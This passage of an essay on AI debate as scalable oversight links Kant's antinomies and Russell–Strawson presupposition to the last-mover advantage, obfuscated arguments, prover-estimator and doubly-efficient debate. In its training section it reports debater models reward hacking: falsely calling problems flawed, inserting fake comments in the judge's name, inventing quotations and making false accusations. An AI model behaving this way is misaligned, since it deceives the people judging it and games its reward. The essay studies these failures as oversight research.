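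Russell's solution is that "the present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that there is now a King of France and he is not bald, which is false. Or it can mean that there is now no bald King of France, which is true. Only the second reading contradicts "the present King of France is bald."

This is very close to Kant's point about the world, and it clears up an ambiguity in his wording. He states the first antinomy as a dispute over whether the world has a beginning or has no beginning, and these look like contradictories. On Russell's analysis, "the world has no beginning" can mean that there is a complete series of past states with no first member, which Kant rejects. It can also mean only that there is no complete series of past states with a first member, which Kant accepts and which does not commit him to an infinite past.

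Peter Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, objected to Russell's account. He held that someone who calls the King of France wise implies that there is a King of France but does not assert it. If there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* reports his observation that we would not reply "That is false" to such a statement, but something like "You must be under a misapprehension". Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, explains that for Russell, "the King of France is bald" entails that there is a king, so it is false if there is none, while for Strawson it presupposes that there is a king, so it can't be true or false if there is none.

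Strawson later limited his claim, accepting in *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964) that some statements of this kind are simply false. If someone says that Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool, and the town has no pool, the statement is false. The missing pool matters less than the missing king because the statement is about how Jones spent his morning, and he must have spent it some other way. Whether a false presupposition ruins a question may therefore depend on what the question is about.

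According to Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell called the use of the word "false" here "purely a verbal question". The choice still has practical consequences for a judge who has to give a verdict. On Russell's view, she can mark both answers false and needs no third label, as long as she may rule on each answer separately. However, people who hear that "the world is finite" is false may conclude that the world is infinite. On Strawson's view, "false" is the wrong label for either answer, and she needs another one for questions that rest on a false assumption.

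The two views agree that neither answer is true, which is all Kant's argument needs. The argument is still valid if we replace "false" with "not true" in lines 2, 3 and 4. A judge therefore doesn't have to settle the debate between Russell and Strawson first. She can return a void verdict, meaning that the question rests on a false presupposition and none of the answers offered is correct. But she has to say which presupposition is false, because "neither answer is true" is also the right verdict on Alaska and Bali if the traveller is going to Hawaii.

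### Looking for the shared assumption

The four-line argument doesn't help anyone find P, but the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey offered some advice on this. In *Universals*, Ramsey (1925) discussed a dispute that seemed stuck and proposed as a "heuristic maxim" that in such cases the truth lies in a third possibility that nobody has yet considered. We can find it only by "rejecting something assumed as obvious by both the disputants".

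The dispute was between Russell and the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. They agreed that the world contains particular things, such as Socrates, and qualities, such as wisdom, and that the two differ fundamentally. They disagreed about whether a quality can be the subject of a statement. Johnson thought it can, as in "unpunctuality is a fault". Russell thought this sentence really means something like "anyone who is unpunctual is to that extent blameworthy", in which unpunctuality is no longer the subject.

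Ramsey noticed that both men assumed a basic division between subject and predicate. He questioned it by comparing two sentences. Socrates is the subject of "Socrates is wise", while wisdom is the subject of "wisdom is a characteristic of Socrates". Ramsey thought the two sentences clearly state the same fact, so he concluded that the difference between subject and predicate is grammatical and cannot support a division among the things themselves.

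Ramsey's maxim applies to more disputes than Kant's argument does, but it proves less. Kant needed to refute both sides. Ramsey thought that Russell's theory and Johnson's both faced objections, but that none of the arguments was decisive and neither theory could be disproved. So he could not infer that their shared assumption was false, and he did not try to. The stalemate led him to examine that assumption, but he needed the two sentences about Socrates as a separate argument against it. Even then, he claimed only to have cast doubt on the distinction between particulars and universals and to have shown that the question needed a new examination.

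## What a deadlock is evidence of

Kant took the parties' skill at refuting each other as evidence that they were quarrelling about nothing. But earlier in the same chapter, he gave a simpler explanation of their victories. In disputes about the world as a whole, the side that attacks always beats the side that has to defend itself. A vigorous fighter can therefore count on winning in a bad cause as well as a good one, if he secures "the right to make the last attack" and does not have to face a reply. The side with the good cause may win, but only because the rules forbid its rival to resume the fight. Kant advised umpires to ignore which cause is the good one and let the two sides fight on. Once they have worn each other out, they may see that the quarrel is futile and part as friends.

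AI debaters cannot argue indefinitely. They have a limited number of turns, and the judge has to give a reward at the end, so one of them always gets the last word. A debate is a deadlock if each side can defeat the other, so that the result depends on something other than the truth. A deadlock is stronger evidence about the question if deadlocks rarely have other causes.

### The last word in feature debate

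Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model that captures Kant's observation. They call it feature debate. In this model the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value of some function of those features. The debate runs like this:

1. Both debaters see the whole world and the question, and each states a number as an answer.
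2. A coin toss decides who speaks first.
3. They take turns, and on each turn a debater reveals one new feature. Both have the same number of turns.
4. The judge starts with a probability for each possible world and updates by Bayes' rule whenever she learns a feature. Her final belief is the average value of the function, given what she has heard.
5. Each debater scores the opponent's distance from that final belief minus his own distance from it.

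The debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. But they choose which features to reveal, and the judge does not account for that choice.

One of the hardest questions for this kind of debate uses XOR, a function that is 1 if an odd number of features are 1 and 0 otherwise. A stairwell light with six switches works this way if flipping any switch turns the light on or off. The light is on when an odd number of switches are up. In this example, all six are up, so the light is off. The judge cannot see the light, and each debater has two turns to tell her the position of one switch per turn.

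If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, her belief that the light is on stays at one half until she has heard about every switch, because any remaining switch could still reverse the light. The best answer for both debaters is then one half, even though the light is either on or off.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the judge thinks each switch has a 99% chance of being down. She starts out 6% confident that the light is on. As she hears of one raised switch after another, her confidence goes to 95%, then 4%, then 97%, then 2%. She is nearly sure at every stage because she never expects another raised switch, and each one reverses her belief. A debater who likes her current belief can keep it in place by telling her something irrelevant, such as the colour of the stairwell door. So whoever speaks last can choose whether she ends up at least 95% confident that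 the light is on or at most 6%.

Kovařík and Carey also calculate the advantage of speaking last. Let H be the judge's final belief when the last speaker wants it high, and L her final belief when the last speaker wants it low, assuming both debaters play as well as they can. H is never smaller than L, because a debater can't do worse by choosing an argument after seeing the opponent's. Suppose the two answers, a and b, both lie between L and H, and a is smaller than b.

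- If the debater who answered b speaks last, the belief ends at H. He scores (H − a) − (H − b), which is b − a.
- If the debater who answered a speaks last, the belief ends at L. He scores (b − L) − (a − L), which is also b − a.

The last speaker therefore gains the whole difference between the two answers, whichever answer he gave. A coin toss decides who gets this last-mover advantage, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. Kovařík and Carey prove that all answers between L and H are equally good for the debaters, so within that range the reward gives them no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one.

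### Reversing the order

This result suggests an easy test, which is to repeat the debate with the same answers but the speaking order reversed, and compare the scores. If the scores differ a lot, Kovařík and Carey say, the debate is "probably far from truth-promoting". The true value must differ from either L or H by at least half the gap between them, and a debater loses nothing by giving the answer at that end, so a wide gap means a large error is possible. The test would also reveal an advantage for the first speaker, which Kovařík and Carey think some real debates may have because the first speaker frames the issue.

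A large difference shows that the debate is unreliable but not why. The question about the stairwell light is sound, since anyone standing in the stairwell could answer it. The judge's belief swung back and forth because she had badly misjudged the switches and the debate ended before she had heard about all of them. In feature debate, every question has an answer in every possible world, so the debaters are never arguing about nothing, yet the last attacker can still always win.

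A small difference between the two speaking orders doesn't guarantee that nothing is wrong, either. When the judge thinks the switches are equally likely to be up or down, her belief stays at one half in both orders, so the test detects no problem. The test also misses questions that are harder to argue from one side. Suppose all six switches are up, and the question is whether they are. The honest debater needs six turns to prove it, while his opponent only has to avoid mentioning any switch. With two turns each, a judge who started with even odds for every switch ends up giving a one in sixteen chance that all six are up, whoever speaks last.

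The order of the arguments makes no difference, for a better reason, when each argument is independent evidence, as when someone lists the pros and cons of buying a car. Each point adds a fixed weight to one side, so the total is the same in any order. Speaking last becomes a powerful advantage when a new argument can reverse the effect of everything before it. A refutation of the kind Kant described does this, because it is meant to defeat the opponent's entire case.

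### Causes of deadlock

The question may rest on a false presupposition. Suppose Alice and Bob debate which of two code changes caused last night's tests to fail. Alice blames the first change and Bob the second. Bob undoes the first change, and the tests still fail. The same happens when Alice undoes the second. Each has refuted the other, because a full disk on the test machine, not either change, caused the failure.

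The rules of a debate can make such a mistake harder to notice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges. They found it unclear whether a claim such as "The King of France is bald" counts as true or false, so they had the debaters argue over which of two answers was better. This lets the judge decide, but one answer can be better argued than the other even when both rest on a false presupposition.

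A deadlock can also arise because the argument never reaches a claim the judge can check. Debate saves her work by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one that she can settle herself. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) represent a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two inputs into a single 0 or 1. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. In a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which gate Bob means and 3 more to check it.

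All of this depends on the judge being able to check the gate. There is a correct answer to how many birds flew over Paris on the day the Bastille fell, but nobody recorded it and nobody can find it out now. In a debate about that number, each debater can keep finding fault with the other's estimate, and the judge has no way to stop them.

The disputes that interested Kant are like this too, since he reserved his method for claims that no experience can test. A false presupposition is therefore never the only possible explanation for a deadlock in one of them, because the parties may be arguing about something real that nobody can check.

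Debaters can also deadlock because they are equally persuasive. Suppose one debater points out the flaw in the other's argument, but the judge responds mainly to confidence and fluency. If both debaters are equally confident and fluent, either answer may win. Kovařík and Carey expect that a stronger debater will sometimes win even from the weaker position, as strong players do in the board game Go. When a developer trains a system by having it debate a copy of itself, the two are equally skilled by design. The fact that each debater wins half the time then means little, so the developer has to count how often each answer wins.

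The remaining cause of a deadlock is an argument so long or obscure that nobody can find its flaw. AI safety researchers have studied this cause most closely, because it could make debate fail even when both debaters know the right answer.

### Arguments too long to search

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In such a case both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of the many steps are faulty, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

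They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and rests F on two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true then so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then splits each claim in two in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. If Bob picks one at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

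Their other example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any smaller factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably tell which, because then he could find the factors, which neither debater can do. The dishonest debater can then reply that one step of the honest proof must also be wrong, but that he can't tell which.

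The judge now has two long arguments, and both debaters are making the same complaint. Every step she checks in the honest argument will be right, and so will almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so his opponent's failure to find a mistake counts in his favour. They had more trouble with the physics problems in their experiments, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final step was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a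 single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

A deadlock of this kind shows nothing about the question. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, and both debaters know it.

### Two protocols against obscure arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

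1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely these are to be true.
4. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Apart from a small reward at the start, Alice earns points only by correctly predicting which way Bob is wrong. Suppose one of her ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can pick one and say it is more likely to be true than he thinks. She will usually be right and gain a little, but one time in ten she will pick the false claim and lose a lot, so on average she gains nothing. Bob therefore wins when neither of them can locate a flaw, whereas Alice won under the older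 rules.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs little more computing power than Alice uses to find good enough estimates. This holds on average over many questions, and only if Alice splits each claim into few parts, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts.

But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting every step a little. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. A step is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on a majority of published studies and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most about a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If the conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100.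 The conclusion could then be certainly wrong even though each claim has only a 1% chance of error, because exactly one claim might be false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and have since joined as authors. The July 2026 version uses the new definition.

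Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument, because a dishonest Alice loses on average however she argues. An honest Alice may also lose if the only argument she knows is unstable, so Alice's defeat does not show that her claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each step. They suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

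These guarantees also assume that training brings the debaters close to their best play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no information, instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou deny that the models' small size fully explains this, but the models had only a billion parameters, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The result shows that training can fail in this way, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems.

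Li and colleagues' protocol needs the same kind of stability, but enforces it by letting Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive. If he contests one of her smaller claims instead, he picks it at random. He doesn't need to know which claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them, which lets him calculate how often to pick each one. If Alice's main claim is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false smaller claim at each level.

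For example, suppose an argument has five levels, each claim rests on a majority of 99 smaller ones, and ρ is 4. The full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but a single debate would catch a dishonest Alice with a probability of at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. After 5,000 debates, she would have less than a 1% chance of escaping. The method does not help with the argument for F that Alice split ten times, because ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels. That gives 2¹⁰, which is also 1,024, and the argument has only 1,024 claims at the bottom.

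Both protocols can therefore stop Alice from winning with an obscure argument, but their theorems assume that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer and that the judge can decide the claims at the bottom. The theorems do not cover false presuppositions or claims that nobody can check. A developer could still learn something by running either protocol twice, once with Alice defending "yes" and once with her defending "no". If she loses both times, she may have no robust argument for the true answer, or neither answer may be true, and the developer could not tell which from the results.

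### How much a deadlock should change the judge's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of the questions people put to debate are ill-posed, meaning that they rest on a false presupposition, and that 80% of ill-posed questions end in deadlock. Suppose also that 20% of sound questions end in deadlock, for any of the other reasons. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 are ill-posed and 40 of these deadlock. Of the 950 sound questions, 190 deadlock. A judge who sees a deadlock should therefore think that the chance of an ill-posed question is

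40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%.

If only 2% of sound questions deadlock, there are 19 of them instead of 190, and the chance is

40 / (40 + 19) ≈ 68%.

The question is still probably sound in the first case and probably not in the second, although nothing about ill-posed questions has changed. The judge needs to know how often debates about sound questions deadlock, and she cannot learn that from the debate she is judging.

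Kant's demand for sincere and competent opponents helps keep this figure small. His proofs are also only a few lines long, and critics have easily found the steps they object to, so the deadlock isn't due to obscure arguments. But he could not give the opponents anything to check their claims against. If there are sound questions about matters beyond all experience, debates about them would probably deadlock often. Mutual refutation would then be weak evidence in the very disputes for which Kant recommended his method.

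Repeating the debate does not help much, because the deadlocks are not independent. If Alice's argument was too long to search, it will still be too long when the debate is repeated, so a sound question that deadlocked once will probably deadlock again under the same conditions. If two deadlocks were independent, the 17% in the first case would rise to about 46%.

Developers could estimate both figures by holding debates on questions they already understand, some sound and some with a deliberately false presupposition. The estimates would be most reliable for questions about as hard as the ones tested. Sound questions with short, easy arguments would rarely deadlock, so a developer who tested only those would overestimate how strongly a later deadlock suggests a false presupposition.

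### Telling the causes apart

A judge can learn more by changing the conditions of the debate than by repeating it. If the argument was too long for the debate, more turns may resolve the deadlock. Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate favours the truth once each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature, because either debater can then settle the question alone. With six turns each, the honest debater in the stairwell could tell the judge about all six switches. If that many turns aren't possible, the judge can ask both sides for arguments that still hold when a single step is wrong.

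To find out whether the debate is deadlocked because there is nothing to check, she can ask the debaters in advance what observation would settle the matter. If they name one and somebody can make it, the deadlock should end. If they agree on one that nobody can make, such as counting the birds over Paris in 1789, the question may be sound, and the right response is abstention, or declining to decide for lack of knowledge.

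Persuasive skill is easier to test for, because the developer can have the debaters swap answers or replace one of them with a weaker debater. If wins depend on the debater rather than the answer, the judge has been rewarding skill. The developer could also have someone rewrite both cases in the same plain style before the judge reads them.

Some deadlocks come from a misunderstanding of the question. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by appointing someone the debaters could ask about the wording. This person did not see the debate, so they could not adjust the meaning to suit one side.

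In the debate about the failed tests, Alice and Bob could each still refute the other even with more turns, better evidence about the two changes and a judge immune to rhetoric. A deadlock that persists under these conditions is much better evidence of a false presupposition than a deadlock nobody has tested. But it is still evidence by elimination, and a deadlock can also occur because a sound question is too hard for the debaters.

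Better evidence comes from stating the suspected assumption and testing it separately. Alice and Bob both assume that one of the two changes caused the failure. Someone can check the disk, free some space and rerun the tests with both changes in place. If the tests pass, neither change was to blame, which explains why both refutations succeeded. Kant had no such test for the assumption that the world is a complete whole. A debate about that assumption could also end in deadlock, for any of the same reasons.

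## What the debaters are rewarded for

In the debate about last night's failed tests, Alice blamed one code change, Bob blamed another, and the real cause was a full disk. Neither debater had much reason to mention the disk. Suppose this was a forced-choice debate with assigned sides, meaning that the organisers assigned the two answers and the judge had to pick one of them. If Bob found out about the disk and reported it, he would refute his own answer as well as Alice's.

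The judge still has to pick a winner. If she tosses a coin, Bob wins half the time, which is no better than he could expect against an equally skilled opponent. If she treats his report as a concession, he loses. Alice is in the same position, so both do best by keeping quiet about the disk and arguing about the code. A debater who is far behind might mention the disk, because a coin toss would raise his chances to half. But he would have just as much reason to say the disk was full when it wasn't.

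During training, debaters learn to repeat whatever has earned them a reward. If attacking a shared premise rarely earns one, they will learn not to do it, even if they can see that the premise is false.

### Free choice of answers

The 2018 proposal avoids part of this problem because the debaters choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues even let both debaters argue for the same answer. They did not want to reward anyone for fooling the judge, partly because that would train AI systems to deceive.

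An answer can be any sentence of moderate length, so Bob could open by saying that a full disk caused the failure and neither change did. If Alice blames the first change, Bob should win because he has said the more useful true thing. The judge still only picks a debater, but by picking Bob she accepts an answer that rejects the question's premise. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered.

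However, Bob has to know about the disk at the start. A debater who changes his answer halfway through loses, and this rule makes it harder to win by lying. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. The liar won about 26% of the games when any wrong guess by the program counted as a win, but about 11% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it.

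The same rule punishes Bob if he blames the second change and then notices the full disk two turns later. The organisers could make an exception for a debater who withdraws his answer because the question is faulty, but a liar who is about to be caught would use it too.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues expected some questions to be too hard for any debate. They proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali for which Alaska has no offsetting advantage, not even one that is too different to compare with it.

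They illustrate the idea with a game that ends in a score. The high player, who moves first, wants a high score, and the low player wants a low one. The debaters disagree about whether the score will be 4 or less if both players play as well as they can, but the debaters have time to play only two moves.

In one version of the game, the low player can always bring the game to an end at 4 or 2. Some lines of play take three moves, but they don't affect the result, so a debater who pleads ignorance should lose. In another version, the high player can open with a move that forces the low player either to end the game at 10, a bad score for him, or to enter a position that takes a third move to resolve. A debater can therefore prove that two moves are not enough by playing the high side and stopping there.

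A plea of ignorance thus becomes a claim that the opponent can attack. If Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to decide, she plays to delay her defeat, and Bob tries to refute her by winning within 100 moves.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which one debater ought to admit ignorance and the other can't win by pointing this out.

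The second version of the game has a definite score of 5 under best play, but two moves are too few to find it. The proposal therefore rewards abstention, and a debater who wants a void verdict has to defend a different claim, that none of the answers is correct. But the same kind of contest could test this claim. If Bob says that neither code change caused the failure, Alice can beat him by showing that one of them did.

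### Proposing and criticizing

In a propose-and-criticize debate, Alice gives an answer and Bob argues only that it is wrong, without defending an answer of his own. If Alice blames the first change, Bob can point to the full disk and win, but his win isn't evidence that the second change was to blame.

This works because the two sides now defend contradictory claims, so exactly one is right. But a verdict of "not correct" covers many kinds of failure. Bob wins if Alice blamed the wrong change, if the disk was full, or if she miscalculated. To learn that the question itself was faulty, a developer has to read Bob's argument or ask the judge for her reasons.

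The protocol by Li and colleagues already lets the critic, Bob, win without disputing any of Alice's claims. He can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which concerns only how she combines her claims. This objection is hard to abuse because Bob has to demonstrate the problem using her rule for combining the claims and the claims she says are true. The judge cannot use a similar calculation to determine whether a question rests on a false presupposition.

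Some versions of the format also let the critic agree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have one model propose an answer and another decide whether to agree with it. They also note that a lone AI adviser looked artificially weak in earlier experiments because it had to defend an answer it would not have endorsed.

### Training a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind in the propose-and-criticize format. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

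A single model played both roles. As Alice it solved a mathematics problem of the kind set in school competitions, and as Bob it criticized the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

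When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while her reward kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But Kenton and colleagues ran the debates at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so slower training may partly explain why accuracy held up for longer.

In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She showed that a sum in the expression could never be less than about 3.62, assumed that it could be that small, and calculated her answer from that. Bob replied that no three positive numbers give this sum. He offered no answer of his own, but the judge ruled for him. Alice's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is about 15.97.

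He was also lucky that the flaw mattered. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a solution with a mistake in it can still reach the right answer, so a judge who sees the mistake may have to solve the problem herself. A false presupposition is more decisive when the answer can't be true without it. If the disk alone caused the failure, the answer that the first change caused it is wrong, however Alice repairs her reasoning.

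### False complaints about sound questions

Both players in this experiment learned to complain about the problems themselves. When Alice trained without a critic, one of her tricks was to declare a problem flawed, despite the instruction "All questions are solvable." The judge often gave such solutions a high reward although the final answer was wrong. She also inserted comments in the name of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part, and was doing this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

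With Bob as critic, most of these tricks disappeared, but late in training Alice still occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example over whether they meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. In further runs with a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. The judge's verdicts became more reliable when Alice had a chance to reply.

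The instructions to Bob, the critic, made little difference. In most runs, he was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. In a few runs, he was instructed to present the strongest evidence against her, and he ended up behaving the same way. Telling debaters to point out false presuppositions is therefore unlikely to work unless they are rewarded for doing so.

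Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that could end in a draw, and these did no better than training without a critic. This is weak evidence against a void verdict, since the trials were preliminary and a draw doesn't commit the judge to any claim about the question. The main experiment used problems that were supposed to be solvable, so it can show how often a judge accepts a false complaint but not how often she would accept a justified one.

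### Adding "ill-posed" as an answer

A simple model shows how much depends on these two rates. Suppose that a forced-choice debate offers a third answer, "the question is ill-posed", and that each debater may choose any of the three. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. Let p be the probability that "ill-posed" beats an ordinary answer when the question really is ill-posed. Let q be the probability that it beats the true answer when the question is sound. If both debaters say "ill-posed", or if both give ordinary answers to an ill-posed question, each wins half the time. For an ill-posed question, Bob's chances of winning are:

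| | Alice gives an ordinary answer | Alice says "ill-posed" |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gives an ordinary answer | 1/2 | 1 − p |
| Bob says "ill-posed" | p | 1/2 |

If p is greater than 1/2, each debater does better by saying "ill-posed", whatever the other does. The judge only has to side with the correct debater more than half the time, so she doesn't have to be very good at recognising ill-posed questions.

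For a sound question, the table is the same with q in place of p and "the true answer" in place of "an ordinary answer". If q is greater than 1/2, both debaters should say "ill-posed" even though they know the true answer, so the judge hears the same false answer from both. Irving and colleagues feared that pleas of ignorance would cause this failure.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, debaters who know whether the question is sound will answer it honestly. A debater who is unsure may not. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability c that the question is ill-posed, and he knows which answer is true if it is sound. If Alice gives an ordinary answer, or the true one if there is one, "ill-posed" wins for him with probability cp + (1 − c)q, while matching her type of answer wins half the time. He should therefore say "ill-posed" if

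c > (1/2 − q) / (p − q).

With these numbers the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, so Bob will call some questions ill-posed that he thinks are probably sound. If q fell to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and he would say whatever he thought more likely.

A debater who doesn't know the true answer has another reason to evade. Suppose his best guess is wrong and would beat Alice's true answer only 10% of the time. If q is 0.3, he triples his chances by calling the question ill-posed. An average value of q can also be misleading. If the judge rejects most false complaints but is easily confused by questions about statistics, skilled debaters will learn to call those questions ill-posed.

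Researchers already measure something similar for true and false answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) gives an example in which the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The protocol's score is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 0.29, and a positive score means that an agent does better by telling the truth than by lying. For the third answer, a positive difference between p and q would not be enough, because the two rates apply to different questions. If p were 0.8 and q 0.6, a debater facing a sound question would evade it, because he could get 0.6 by evading and only 0.5 by giving the true answer.

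The organisers can lower q by requiring any debater who calls a question ill-posed to name its false presupposition. A vague complaint then earns no credit, and the opponent has a definite claim to attack. To call the question about the two changes confused, Bob has to say that neither caused the failure, and Alice can then ask what did.

### What a yes-or-no guarantee leaves out

The theorems about debate don't remove the need to check the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debates in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if a dishonest one can use far more. Their definitions start from a set L, which contains exactly the questions whose answer is yes. A protocol then has to meet two conditions:

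- Completeness: if the question is in L, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with a probability of at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the question is not in L, an honest Bob keeps that probability at or below s, whatever Alice does.

Here c is more than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2. An ill-posed question is not in L, since its answer is not yes. Suppose the question is whether the first change caused the failure, when in fact the disk caused it. The protocol should return 0, which is correct as long as 0 means only "not yes".

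A problem arises if a developer has two answers in mind and uses 1 to mean that the first change was to blame and 0 to mean that the second was. The protocol returns 0, as guaranteed, and she concludes that the second change was to blame. She has treated contraries as contradictories, which is the mistake Kant found in the dispute about the world. She could not detect this mistake from the theorem.

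Other questions fall outside the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that some long and careful procedure, which may use human judgment many times, would settle the question. If human judgment varies, the procedure must return yes with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. Suppose a contract contains a clause so ambiguous that, when asked whether it covers subcontractors, the procedure returns yes half the time. A probability of 1/2 meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to a debate over this clause.

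The judge in such a debate would still output 0 or 1, but no guarantee would cover that output. Similarly, a kitchen scale guaranteed up to five kilograms may still display a number for a ten-kilogram sack. Repeating the debate wouldn't help either, because a majority vote over many debates makes a reliable judge more reliable but can't turn an even split into an answer.

Li and colleagues do define a third output. Instead of returning 0 or 1, the rule that combines Alice's smaller claims may reject the way she has divided up a question. The rejection applies only to her division, not to the question itself.

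### Debating the presupposition first

The organisers could first hold a separate debate about the presupposition, asking whether either change caused the failure. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and exactly one of the debaters is right. Bob now wins by reporting the full disk, and the judge never has to choose between the two changes. The judge has rejected both answers to the original question, but only by deciding a different one.

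Holding such a debate before every question would produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of questions are ill-posed and that the judge decides 90% of these preliminary debates correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, she would rightly reject 45 ill-posed ones and wrongly reject 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of her rejections would be mistaken.

The organisers can do better by holding the extra debate only when a debater asks for it and making him lose the whole game if his challenge fails. If the judge is as reliable as before, a justified challenge succeeds 90% of the time and a false one only 10%. A debater who could get an even chance by giving the true answer would not risk a false challenge. This would prevent most of the 95 false alarms. The rest would come from debaters whose chances were already below 10% and from those who misjudged the question.

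Whatever the reward, the debaters cannot challenge a presupposition that neither of them has thought of.

The new question also has presuppositions. Asking whether either change caused last night's failure assumes that the tests failed last night. If the report came from an old run, that assumption is false, and a debater could challenge it. Someone could then challenge the evidence about the report's date. These challenges would soon reach something the judge can check, such as a timestamp, but the challenges in Kant's dispute would not.

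### Debaters who do not believe what they say

Kant wanted both sides of a staged conflict to argue sincerely. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when AI debaters argue for or against what they appear to believe. The researchers started with 300 questions on which people disagree, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each of four language models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

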